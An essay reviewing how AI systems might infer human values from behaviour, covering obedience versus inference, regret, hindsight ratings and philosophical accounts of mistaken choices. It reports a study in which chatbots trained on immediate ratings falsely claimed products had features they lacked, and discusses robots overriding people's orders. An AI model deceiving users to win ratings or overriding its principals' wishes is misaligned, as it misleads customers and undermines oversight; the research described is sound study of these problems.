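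This argument is reasonable for a system that copies people, but weaker for one that optimises a learned reward function. If such a system infers that the smoker values cigarettes, it has no reason to stop at his usual number. It could find him cheaper and stronger ones and help him avoid places where he can't smoke. Occasionally he throws away a packet because he wants to quit. A system that has learned that he values smoking will treat this as a slip and may buy him another packet, preserving his mistake by overriding his wish to quit.

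A powerful optimiser also changes people's circumstances. Skalse and Abate prove that when a learner has the right error model, its remaining uncertainty is harmless in the environment where it observed the person, but may be harmful elsewhere. They also cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 proof that, under certain assumptions, optimising a reward function that leaves out some of what matters can lead to arbitrarily bad results.

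Mistaking errors for values is safer than mistaking values for errors only while a system stays close to what people already do. Developers have a commercial reason to build systems that depart from it, because customers will often pay more for a system that improves on their decisions. The more behaviour a system attributes to error, the more decisions it can try to improve, and the more likely it is to override something people care about.

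### Obeying orders or inferring values

If the system obeyed her, the mother could protect her child by ordering it to leave the money alone. But people also give bad orders. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it drives too fast in snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch it to manual control by accident.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to compare obedience with inference. In each round, a person gives a robot an order and the robot decides whether to obey. Both want what is best by the person's values, but only she knows them, and she sometimes gives the wrong order. An obedient robot follows every order, while an inferring robot estimates her values from all her orders so far and does whatever seems best by that estimate.

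The tea drinker from earlier presses the coffee button by accident one morning in ten, and an obedient robot gives her coffee on those mornings. An inferring robot gives her tea every time once it has learned that she prefers it. Milli and colleagues prove that, if the robot's assumptions are correct, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, and eventually does better if the person sometimes errs. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

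Now suppose that on those mornings she really wants coffee because she has slept badly, and the machine's model doesn't include sleep. The obedient machine will then be right every time and the inferring one wrong. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out things the person cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than an obedient robot. A robot whose model included irrelevant things obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than an obedient one. They therefore recommend including too much in the model rather than too little.

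The simplest inferring robot picks the values that make the person's orders most likely, and it acts the same even if its β is wrong. The robot that would be best if all its assumptions were correct also considers which values were likely beforehand, and a wrong β can change what it does.

The simpler robot can also check its own model. Suppose the model covers only whether a driver likes or dislikes speed, and she can choose 20, 30 or 40 miles an hour. If she likes speed, 40 is best, and if she dislikes it, 20 is best. Neither preference explains an order to drive at 30, so the model must be missing something, such as safety. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders while it checked whether its model could explain each one separately. If too many could not be explained, the robot kept obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when its model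 was missing something, and just as well when it wasn't.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience. The people in their simulations made only random errors, and the commuter is a harder case. An obedient robot will buy her every lottery ticket she orders, and one that assumes her errors are random will buy even more. The check won't detect this, because either buying or refusing a ticket can be explained by whether someone likes lottery tickets.

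## Regret, stated wishes and hindsight as evidence

An observer who can't tell from the commuter's purchases whether she is making a mistake could ask her. She might say that she regrets buying lottery tickets, write down what she wants, or rate her purchases after seeing how they turned out. These reports are behaviour too, so by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem they can't show whether she is making a mistake unless the observer assumes something about when to believe her. But that assumption may be easier to defend than assuming that whatever she buys is good for her.

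### Regret as a sign of error

In an online essay, *normative assumptions regret*, Armstrong suggests assuming that the regret people feel and express is true information about what they value. This is appealing because an AI could then weigh the smoker's regret against his purchases when inferring what he values.

Armstrong gives the example of a man who has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone as a present. The man says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone. This doesn't show which he would rather have, because he may just like saying those words on those occasions. If we assume that his regret is honest, then he prefers the sword. But he may still be either a rational man who says what he feels or a man who always does the opposite of what he intends, and who therefore tells the truth about wanting the sword when he intends to lie.

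Watching a person try to influence which present he gets would help us judge whether he is rational. If he tries to get a sword and then says he is happy with it, he probably is. He could instead be good at getting presents and hopeless at lying, but that explanation is more complicated, and it becomes less plausible if he behaves the same way with other presents. Simplicity alone couldn't separate sensible accounts of a person from absurd ones, but it helps once we assume that regret is honest.

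Armstrong says this assumption "kinda" gives a good definition of what people value. A man who tells his grandmother that he loves the phone she gave him may only be being polite. The learner therefore has to know when people mean what they say, and a long list of exceptions would bring back the complexity that the assumption was supposed to avoid. Armstrong suggests asking people which expressions of regret are genuine, or looking for signs of real regret in the brain and body. One reader adds that some people might regret every choice they make, and their regret would then not show what they prefer.

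Armstrong also warns against building a system that only minimises regret. *Choice begets regret*, another online essay, helps to show why with an example of three people who have the same preferences. It measures regret as the gap between the best option each person could have taken and the one they took. John's regret is 10, Kim's is 50 and Liam's is 700. Liam has the most regret because he had more options, even though he did best of the three. If the options are fixed, narrowing this gap is the same as getting people more of what they want. But a system that controls the options could eliminate Liam's regret by removing the options that were better than the one he took.

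### Luck and memory

Regret also depends on luck, so people can regret a good bet that loses and feel no regret about a bad one that wins. These errors don't average out when the outcome that matters is rare. Suppose one house in 500 burns down each year, and a family that couldn't afford to rebuild buys insurance. In 499 years out of 500, they pay the premium and get nothing back. If they regret buying the insurance each time, an AI that learns from their regret will recommend canceling the policy.

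The commuter probably regrets her losing tickets, so a learner that relied on regret would correctly infer that she should stop buying them. But it would infer the same about a much better lottery, because she would still lose almost every time. For example, a $2 ticket with a 1 in 50 million chance of $300 million is worth $6 if every prize dollar counts in full.

In a later essay, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about a decision. Someone who says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it" is admitting a mistake, whereas the insured family has no reason to say this. A learner could count only regret about decisions, but it would then depend on people remembering accurately what they knew at the time, and people who have just lost money often feel that they should have seen the loss coming.

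Memory changes over longer periods too. A woman who turned down a job abroad may regret it ten years later because she remembers the salary and has forgotten how ill her father was that spring. She is also comparing her life with a guess about how the job would have gone. If she was relieved after one year and sorry after ten, the learner has two conflicting reports about one choice and needs another assumption to decide between them.

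### Scoring the decision instead of the outcome

Formal regret avoids the problem of luck because it depends only on the odds. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use it to interpret people's ratings.

Engineers often train robots and game-playing programs by showing people two short clips of behaviour and asking which they prefer. The engineers usually assume that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues object that judging clips by total reward can favour bad decisions with lucky results, such as buying a lottery ticket that wins, and that it ignores the situation at the end of the clip. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and stops just before the crash, while the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has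 the higher total because the scrape loses points and the crash into the wall hasn't happened yet.

Knox and colleagues instead assume that people prefer the clip with less formal regret, which they calculate for each action and add up:

formal regret of an action = value of the best action available − value of the action taken

Both values are averages over everything that could happen next, assuming perfect decisions from then on. If only money counts, the earlier $2 ticket with a 1 in 300 million chance of $300 million returns $1 on average, so buying it has a formal regret of $1 and keeping the money has none. The table shows how often a noisy-rational rater would prefer a clip of someone keeping the money, if β is 1 per dollar.

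| The other clip shows | Rater judges by total reward | Rater judges by formal regret |
|---|---|---|
| Someone buying a ticket that loses | 88% | 73% |
| Someone buying the ticket that wins | Almost never | 73% |

Both ways of judging are valid, since winning the lottery is better than losing it and buying the ticket is still a bad decision. The learner draws the wrong conclusion when the rater judges one way and it assumes the other. If she prefers the winning clip because of the prize, a learner that assumes she is judging decisions will infer that buying tickets is wise. If she prefers the clip of someone keeping their $2 because that was the better decision, a learner that adds up rewards will infer that she would rather have $2 than $300 million.

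The learner starts without the reward function, so it tries many candidates, computes each clip's formal regret under each one, and keeps the candidate that best predicts the ratings. Knox and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons from people who judge by formal regret, the learner will find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

They also prove that total reward can't guarantee this. One reason is that both clips in a pair have the same length, so adding two points to every step doesn't change how they compare. But it can change the best policy. If a delivery driver loses a point for each step until she arrives, the addition makes her gain a point per step instead, so she gets the most reward by never arriving.

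Knox and colleagues then collected people's ratings for a simple delivery game. Formal regret predicted the ratings better than total reward did, and the reward functions it produced led to better play. But nothing in the game happened by chance, so these ratings don't show how people judge a lucky decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how they are asked.

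Their model also assumes that raters can recognise a good decision. As long as the commuter misjudges the odds, she will rate buying a ticket as a good decision, and a learner that uses formal regret will treat her rating as correct.

### Training people to fit the model

If people can judge by either total reward or formal regret, researchers can try to make them use the one the learner's model is based on. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. They taught every rater these values, then tried to steer some towards total reward and others towards formal regret.

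| What the researchers did | Raters per group | Closer to total reward? | Closer to formal regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught raters to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game and collected ratings in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | Not clearly |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The reworded versions asked which path had better immediate outcomes, or which reflected better decision-making. The researchers think that learning to calculate formal regret and then learning a new game may have tired the raters, since they said it was harder to concentrate.

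Only one of the experiments involved luck. In it, the researchers added tunnels that carried the vehicle to a random place. Asking ten people which path reflected better decision-making did not move their ratings significantly towards formal regret. Asking another ten which path they would prefer to start with did move their ratings towards it, although the researchers had designed that question to produce a different standard. So it isn't yet clear how to get people to ignore luck when they rate a decision.

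Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they are not trying to change what raters value, only how they express it. This seems fair for the delivery game. The researchers had set the points, so they could check what the learner inferred, and the steered ratings usually led to better play. The main exception was the group that had learned to calculate total reward, whose ratings led to worse play. When the training worked, it corrected a mismatch between what raters meant by a rating and how the learner interpreted it.

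Training would not correct the commuter's mistake. As long as she misjudges the odds, she will say she decided better on a morning when she bought a lottery ticket than on one when she didn't. Her answer may fit the learner's model perfectly and still be wrong. Training could even hide that she enjoys daydreaming about the prize, if the trainer teaches her to count only money in her ratings.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting ratings of both outcomes and decisions. For a lottery, the outcome ratings would show that people would rather win than lose, while the decision ratings would show that people who know the odds think a ticket is a bad buy.

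### Instructions against choices

People can also say what they want in advance. A manager may be prejudiced and wish he weren't, and he can tell an AI this even if none of his hiring decisions reflect it. But Armstrong argues in *Learning (meta-)preferences* that a learner which assumes people know and pursue their true values has no reason to trust their words over their choices, or the reverse. It can't solve this by learning from examples of honest and dishonest statements, because people would have to label the examples, which Armstrong describes in *Normative assumptions* as just asking humans again.

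Even honest people may find it hard to write down what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI agent learns more about people from their instructions or from their choices. Their results cover 267 American adults, after excluding 29 people, mostly for pasting text into their instructions.

Each person chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, with the average payment and other statistics on display. They then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose on their behalf, and could look back at their choices while writing. The agent's picks could decide their bonus, so they had a reason to write clearly. Afterwards they chose for themselves in 13 new but similar pairs. Ellis and Huang gave one agent a person's first 13 choices and another only the instructions, and scored both on how well they matched the new choices. Both agents used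 Claude Opus 4.5. The participants didn't know that their later choices would be used for scoring.

| What the agent had to go on | Later choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The gap between choices and instructions is only three points, but it is statistically clear. It matters more than its size suggests because an agent with no information about the person already scored 65%, and instructions added only six points to that while choices added nine. Two choices were enough to match the instructions if they were hard ones or came from the kind of problem that produces the Allais paradox.

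An AI's instructions did almost as well as the choices, so words can convey most of the information. People seem to have trouble putting it into words. Their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's, and contained "expected" and "value" much less often.

Choices predicted better than instructions for 46% of people, instructions predicted better for 28%, and there was no difference for the rest. People who more often showed Allais-type patterns were harder to predict, especially from their instructions. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people may have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe but still affect their choices.

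Each person also chose which agent would act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that matched them better, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing. Most people chose the agent they thought would do at least as well as the other, but they were often wrong.

All these figures measure how well an agent predicts what someone does later, so an agent that reproduces a person's errors will score well. Suppose a man writes "always take the higher average payment", but breaks this rule in four of the 13 new pairs because he is drawn to a big prize. An agent that follows the rule will match nine of his choices, or 69%. One that has learned his weakness for big prizes might match 12, or 92%, while earning him less on average. If he meant what he wrote, the agent with the higher score serves him worse. But he may really like big prizes, and have written the rule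 because it sounded sensible.

Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when their words and choices differ, for example because of temptation. Their own experiment involved little temptation and showed all the odds, so many of the choices may simply reflect how people feel about risk. In the smoker's case, an agent he had told to help him quit would score worse than one that had only his record.

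The underlying AI model can also affect how much an agent relies on what people say rather than what they choose. Ellis and Huang gave some agents both people's instructions and their choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

Some people haven't settled on what they want. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) studied how people describe long projects to an AI, and found that they often lacked a clear picture of the result they wanted and hoped the AI would help them work it out. An agent that strictly followed their first instructions might act on only a guess.

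### Rating advice after its consequences

People who rate advice as soon as they get it can't yet know whether it was good, which is one reason they reward flattery. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of waiting to rate advice in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation).

Liang and colleagues trained small chatbots to advise customers on shopping, restaurants and courses. A larger language model, Llama 3.1, played the customers and provided the ratings. In the shopping task, a customer wants something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses one of three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. For each task, the researchers collected 11,000 comparisons between pairs of conversations and kept 1,200 further examples for testing.

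The customer's actual result is scored separately from her rating. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature she needs scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. If she pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television costs $800, she scores 0.8.

When the customers rated advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while their real results got worse. In the main shopping test, the average result ended below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. When the customers rated the advice after learning what they had bought, both satisfaction and real results rose, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions was suitable.

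The method works because it removes the chatbot's incentive to make false claims. A customer who rates advice immediately is rating the outcome she expects, which the chatbot can inflate with a false claim. In the hindsight version, a simulation works out what happens after the purchase without using the conversation, so a false claim can still influence what she buys but can't change how a given product turns out. Even if the simulation is inaccurate, the chatbot can't exploit its errors by making rosier claims.

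Liang and colleagues also tested the chatbots on people in an online study, and report that hindsight training improved both participants' results and their satisfaction. But the customers in training were simulated, and the researchers decided what counted as a good result for them. Shopping also suits hindsight because a buyer soon finds out whether a television has 8K resolution.

Insurance would be harder to judge this way. A house with a 1 in 500 chance of burning down each year has a 98% chance of getting through ten simulated years without a fire. A rater who sees no fire may conclude that the adviser who recommended insurance wasted her money. The simulation could show her the odds instead, but people misjudge odds. For the smoker, it would have to show decades of life with and without cigarettes, and someone would have to decide how much he would miss them.

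For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends, then asks again when it detects related activity. For example, someone who asked for travel advice might get the second request when a booking confirmation arrives by email. Over two weeks, the extension recorded 182 conversations from eight participants, who gave follow-up answers about 71 of them. When participants changed their rating of how much they trusted the chatbot, they mostly lowered it, often after checking other sources or looking at their options again.

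The study had only eight people and its result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045), so it is weak evidence that trust generally falls. The booking email also doesn't prove that anyone followed the advice. But the study shows a practical way to ask people about advice after they have had a chance to use it.

### Choosing what to ask

A learner can save people time by asking only about what it doesn't know. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee by demonstration. She keeps the mug away from her laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people, because she can't think about everything at once. A robot that assumes every part of her demonstration is deliberate may draw a false conclusion about how close to people she wants the mug to be.

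Their robot first estimates which features of the task she neglected, using an earlier method that looks for such features in the demonstrations. It keeps what it learned about the laptop and discards what it learned about distance from people. It then shows her pairs of routes, chosen to reduce its uncertainty most, and asks which she prefers. The routes in a pair tend to differ in how close they come to a person. In simulations, this improved the robot's results by 13% after five questions, compared with a standard method that kept the misleading lesson.

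The robot can also tell her what it is unsure about and ask her to concentrate on that. Merker and colleagues tried this with 12 people, who answered ten questions for each task. Choosing better questions and explaining the robot's uncertainty each improved what it learned, and doing both worked best. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, though people did not clearly prefer getting them.

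When people concentrate on one feature, their answers no longer show how to weigh it against the others. In some of the simulations, explanations helped for the first few questions and then made the results worse. In the user study, one participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the highlighted feature. The researchers had told participants what the robot should aim for, so the study didn't test whether people's aims were good for them.

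A well-chosen question could still help with the commuter. Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to two explanations, that she loves lottery tickets for their own sake and that she buys them for the prize because she misjudges the odds. Both predict 70 purchases on 100 ordinary mornings, so watching more ordinary mornings won't help the learner tell them apart. If someone shows her the odds, though, she will still buy on 70 mornings in 100 if she loves tickets, but on only about 12 in 100 if she had misjudged the odds. If she then buys three tickets in ten mornings, misjudgement becomes about nine times as likely as love of tickets. This assumes that knowing the odds improves her choices, and that the learner's possible explanations included misjudgement.

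A learner that chooses its questions can also influence the answers. It could tell the commuter that her chance of winning is 1 in 300 million, or that somebody wins every few months. Both may be true, but she will probably buy more tickets after hearing about the winners. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong suggests avoiding such manipulation by having the AI work out what a person valued in the past from behaviour it can no longer affect, such as last year's. For the commuter, that would mean using a record of mornings when nobody had shown her the odds.

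## Who decides that a choice was a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that behaviour alone can't provide a standard for calling the ticket buyer's or the smoker's choices mistakes. Philosophers and economists have proposed several standards, mostly without AI in mind. Most of these would count it as a mistake when a man takes the wrong medicine because he misread the label, but they differ on whether the smoker is making a mistake and on what a false hope is worth.

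### What people would want if they knew more

The economist John Harsanyi looked for a standard based only on a person's own wishes. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguishes a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the right state of mind for choosing. Harsanyi accepts that people can want things that are bad for them, but only in the sense that what they are trying to get conflicts with their own deeper preferences.

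In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi describes Ron, who has pneumonia and wrongly thinks a certain medicine is the best treatment, so he asks for it even though it won't work. If he knew the medical facts, he would ask for a different medicine, and a helper should give him that one. The woman who buys a lottery ticket every Friday is like Ron if she would keep her money once she learned the true odds.

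Bad odds alone don't make buying a lottery ticket a mistake. Harsanyi describes a Mr X who pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1,000, which returns $1 on average. If he knows this and still buys, winning must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing $5, although the prize is only 200 times as large. That could be sensible if he badly needs a car and has no other way to pay the deposit. The commuter's $2 ticket for a $300 million prize is harder to justify this way, because the average prize dollar would have to be worth twice as much to her as the dollars she spends. The first few thousand dollars might be worth that much if she needs a car, but the rest would hardly be.

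Harsanyi also gives the example of Jack, a smoker who decides after much thought that the pleasure isn't worth the risk to his health, but still lights up whenever the urge comes. Harsanyi counts the wish to quit as Jack's preference because Jack would choose to satisfy that desire if he could, even though his desire to smoke may feel more intense and certainly has more effect on what he does. But Harsanyi wants some sign that Jack means it, such as a visit to a doctor for help.

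Another addict might think just as carefully and decide that he is better off with the drug. By Harsanyi's standard, he would be right about his own interests. Harsanyi mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather be in pain than lose the ability to think clearly. Most patients would presumably choose the painkillers, and a helper using this standard would respect both decisions.

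An AI could easily take the standard of full information too far. Harsanyi points out that most everyday preferences come from habit and a small sample of the alternatives. A man who drinks coffee every morning has probably never compared it with everything else he could drink, so he can't know that he would still choose it with full information. But he likes it, a better drink would improve his life very little, and the habit saves him the trouble of deciding.

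Harsanyi also excludes what he calls spurious preferences, even if they survive reflection, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to wash again or a taste that someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. This seems reasonable, but it gives back to the observer some of the judgement that Harsanyi wanted to leave to each person, because someone has to decide whether the hand-washer has a compulsion or just cares a lot about clean hands.

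### A better-informed adviser

What a fully informed person wants for himself can be useless to someone less informed. If the ticket buyer knew everything, including next week's winning numbers, she would want a ticket. The philosopher Peter Railton avoids this problem by treating the informed self as an adviser. In a 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), he imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and removing every fault in his reasoning. He calls the result A+. Railton holds that what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's actual position.

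Railton's example is Lonnie, a tourist who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would upset his stomach further. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this and also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear liquids. Taking everything into account, Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids.

People don't usually have such an adviser, but Railton thinks experience partly takes the adviser's place. Lonnie happens to see a familiar 7-Up sign, drinks several bottles and feels better the next day. After a few more trips, he chooses clear drinks whenever he is ill abroad, perhaps without knowing why they help. Railton warns that this kind of learning is unreliable, especially when the link between a choice and its result is indirect.

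The Friday buyer can hardly learn her odds from experience. At one ticket a week and a one-in-ten-million chance of winning, she would wait about 190,000 years on average for a win. Even with the one-in-a-hundred-thousand chance she believes she has, she would wait about 1,900 years. The smoker does get feedback, but feels the relief within seconds and the illness only decades later.

In 1995 the philosopher Connie Rosati argued against the idea of an ideal adviser, and Norlin (1995) reviewed her arguments. She objects that the adviser may care about the wrong things. For example, a woman might freely tell her friends their faults. Her adviser has to feel the friends' embarrassment to understand what this does to them. But if the woman has no such empathy, she may have no reason to care what this much more sensitive adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order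 chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate lover wants her to.

Rosati also doubts that there could be one such adviser. A person can taste peach and liquorice ice cream and say which she likes. Choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined insensitivity is different, because living either life changes what a person is able to feel. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives might no longer have a settled character on which to base a preference.

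Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that her arguments apply to an adviser who knows everything about the options, and that the standard could instead be what a person would want if she knew as much as she is capable of knowing. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* instead treats a person's ideals about what sort of person to be as part of her motivation, so the adviser has to consider them.

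Rosati's two objections do little to help the ticket buyer's case. Her adviser differs from her only in knowing the odds, and learning them would not make her a different person. Jack has less need of an adviser because he has already made up his mind. The objections matter more for a contented smoker of 25 who has never thought of stopping. To compare forty years of smoking with forty years without it, his adviser would have to know what it is like to be each of the two rather different old men he could become.

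The philosopher David Enoch raises a more basic objection. He asks why, if wanting things makes them good, we should look beyond what people actually want. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, explains the objection with a watch. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because there is a correct time for it to show. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, a flat battery would do no harm. Similarly, improving someone's desires before using them to decide what is good for that person suggests that there was already a right answer for the desires to match, in which case the desires don't make that answer right.

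Sobel answers with an example about tasting ice cream. Someone who wants to know which flavour she likes best should rinse her mouth between flavours and be about equally hungry for each. She can do this without believing that there is a correct flavour. She is making sure that her preference is a response to the ice cream, unaffected by other things such as the taste of toothpaste. Sobel says people need information about their options for the same reason, so that their desires respond to what the options are really like.

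This is a good reason to correct the ticket buyer, because the odds are part of what she is buying. It is a weaker reason to disregard Jack's craving for a cigarette, because he knows exactly what the next one will be like. To rank Jack's calm judgement above his urge, Harsanyi must also claim that people choose better when calm, which is a claim about which of Jack's moods should take precedence.

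### Asking a machine to work it out

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies the same idea to a very powerful AI. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request his "decision" and uses "volition" for what Fred would want if he knew better. A helper who hands over box A because Fred asked for it hasn't really helped him.

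Volitions differ greatly in how far they are from a person's present wishes, which Yudkowsky calls distance. Fred would agree at once that he wants box B if someone showed him what was inside. He would accept other conclusions only after years of education, and some he might never be able to understand. Volitions can also be unpredictable, which Yudkowsky calls spread, or contradict themselves, which he calls muddle. A man is muddled, for example, if he doesn't want a banana when he has one but complains when he has none.

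The extrapolation covers who people would like to be as well as what they would like to know. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve. Fred says Steve is a danger to others, but his real reason is hatred, and he sincerely hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred doesn't include killing Steve, because Fred without the hatred would be horrified by the idea. Harsanyi reaches the same result by accepting that malice may be among a person's true preferences but refusing to count it when working out what is good for society. Yudkowsky's method suits Jack better, because it would count his wish to be free of the craving as part of what he wants.

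Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should extrapolate the wishes of all humanity and act where they agree. A strong and settled wish of 10% of people could outweigh a mild and muddled wish of 60%. The AI should also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, the AI might be justified in stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not in filling everyone's life with them. If people's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

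These precautions reduce the risk of taking orders from a stranger, which was Rosati's objection. But they don't specify how to do the extrapolation, so an AI would still need an error model for Fred. Yudkowsky calls the extrapolation "something complicated" and says that his measures of distance, spread and muddle are ad hoc.

He also treats people and machines differently. He thinks a friend shouldn't extrapolate Fred's wishes beyond what Fred would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too fond of running other people's lives. But he doesn't think a genie would be helping Fred if it warned him about a dangerous wish and then granted it anyway. An AI might well lack our taste for meddling, but it is less clear that it would be better at working out what Fred wants,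 because a learner can go badly wrong when its model of human error is slightly off.

### Keeping the choices and discarding the misunderstandings

In a 2009 article, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to do without imagined selves. They kept people's actual choices as the standard but proposed discarding those a person made while misunderstanding the options. Among the remaining choices, one option counts as better than another if the person never picks the second when the first is available.

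They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left, step into the road, and get hit by traffic from the right. The visitors want to cross safely, and anyone can check that they misread the situation. Nobody would infer from their choice that they like being run over or enjoy looking left.

The Friday ticket is an equally easy case. A short quiz shows that the buyer is wrong about the odds, so only the choices she makes after learning them count. The commuter's case shows how cautious the rule is. Once she knows the odds, she still buys on 30 mornings in 100 and refuses on the other 70. If all those choices count, neither the ticket nor the money counts as better for her, and the rule can't be used to advise her.

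The smoker's choices conflict in the same way. On Sunday he signs up for a course to help him quit, and on Monday he smokes. To judge what is good for him, an economist has to discard some of these choices. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel gave a reason to discard Monday's. Repeated use trains the brain to expect more pleasure than the drug will give whenever it meets a cue, such as the smell of smoke. Someone who lights a cigarette just after a cue is therefore also acting on a kind of misunderstanding.

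One objection is that choosing which decisions to discard is itself a value judgement. A tobacco company could say that the smoker's decision on Sunday was the distorted one, because he had just watched a frightening film about lung cancer. He already knew the statistics. The film changed how vividly he imagines being ill, and no quiz can establish how vividly he should imagine it. The limits that phone users set for themselves raise the same difficulty.

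In later work, Bernheim calls a choice a mistake only if the person misperceived the options and would have picked a different one if they had seen them correctly. This definition relies less on the economist's own opinion of what is good for people. It also means that many of the smoker's cigarettes don't count as mistakes, unless the evidence about cues is good enough to show that he misjudges how much he will enjoy each one.

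### Whether there is a rational self underneath

Many economists who study mistakes write as if each of us had an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and bad reasoning kept us from acting on them. In a 2016 article, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that nobody has given a good psychological reason to believe in this agent.

Infante and colleagues discuss a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter, which is cake on some days and fruit on others. The usual account is that a customer has a true preference between the two and the display distracts her from it. Infante and colleagues imagine someone with unlimited powers of reasoning but otherwise ordinary human feelings. If he also wants the cake more when it is right in front of him, it is hard to say what error he has made, since he knows all the facts about the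 cake and has drawn no false conclusion. Economists want their models to show people choosing consistently across different displays, but correct reasoning doesn't obviously require this.

The point also applies to workers and their pension plans. Asking which enrolment rule reveals their real preference assumes that they have one. Some may have no view about saving for old age beyond a willingness to accept the default on the form. An AI that tried to infer such a worker's preferred savings rate would probably produce an estimate even though no such preference exists.

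This criticism is weaker against judgements about particular facts. Fred doesn't need a complete and consistent set of preferences to want the diamond more than an empty box. Bernheim has also replied that his method needs no inner agent, because it compares some choices with others without relying on what lies behind them. But Infante and colleagues do weaken the case for correcting everything that economists call a bias. If a man finds losses more painful than equal gains are pleasant, he may be making a mistake, or that may just be how losses feel to him.

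Sugden concludes that even if people have no hidden set of preferences for policy to satisfy, economists can still ask whether people have the opportunity to get whatever they might turn out to want. He judges how well a market serves people by the range of options open to them, whether or not they choose consistently. This standard suits what he calls a responsible person, who treats all her past and future actions as her own, whether or not she now approves of them.

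On this view the lottery should stay on sale and the kiosk shouldn't lie about the odds. Sugden's standard fits the smoker less well. Jack would be glad if the shop near his office stopped selling cigarettes, so having more options is worse for him. Sugden can reply that Jack will want a cigarette on Monday, and that Monday's Jack is as much Jack as Sunday's. This reply is consistent, but it gives no weight to Jack's own opinion that Monday's Jack gets in the way of what Sunday's Jack wants.

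### The liberty to be wrong

Someone may be certain that a choice is a mistake and still have no right to prevent it. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) is the best-known statement of this view. Mill argued that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to force him to do anything, though it is a good reason to argue with him.

Mill thought we may pull a man back from a bridge if he doesn't know that it will certainly collapse and there is no time to warn him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only dangerous, Mill would have us warn him and then let him decide. By that rule, a helper may tell the ticket buyer her odds and must then let her buy. Mill made an exception for people too agitated or absorbed to think. It is unclear from his rule whether a craving is enough to put the smoker in that group.

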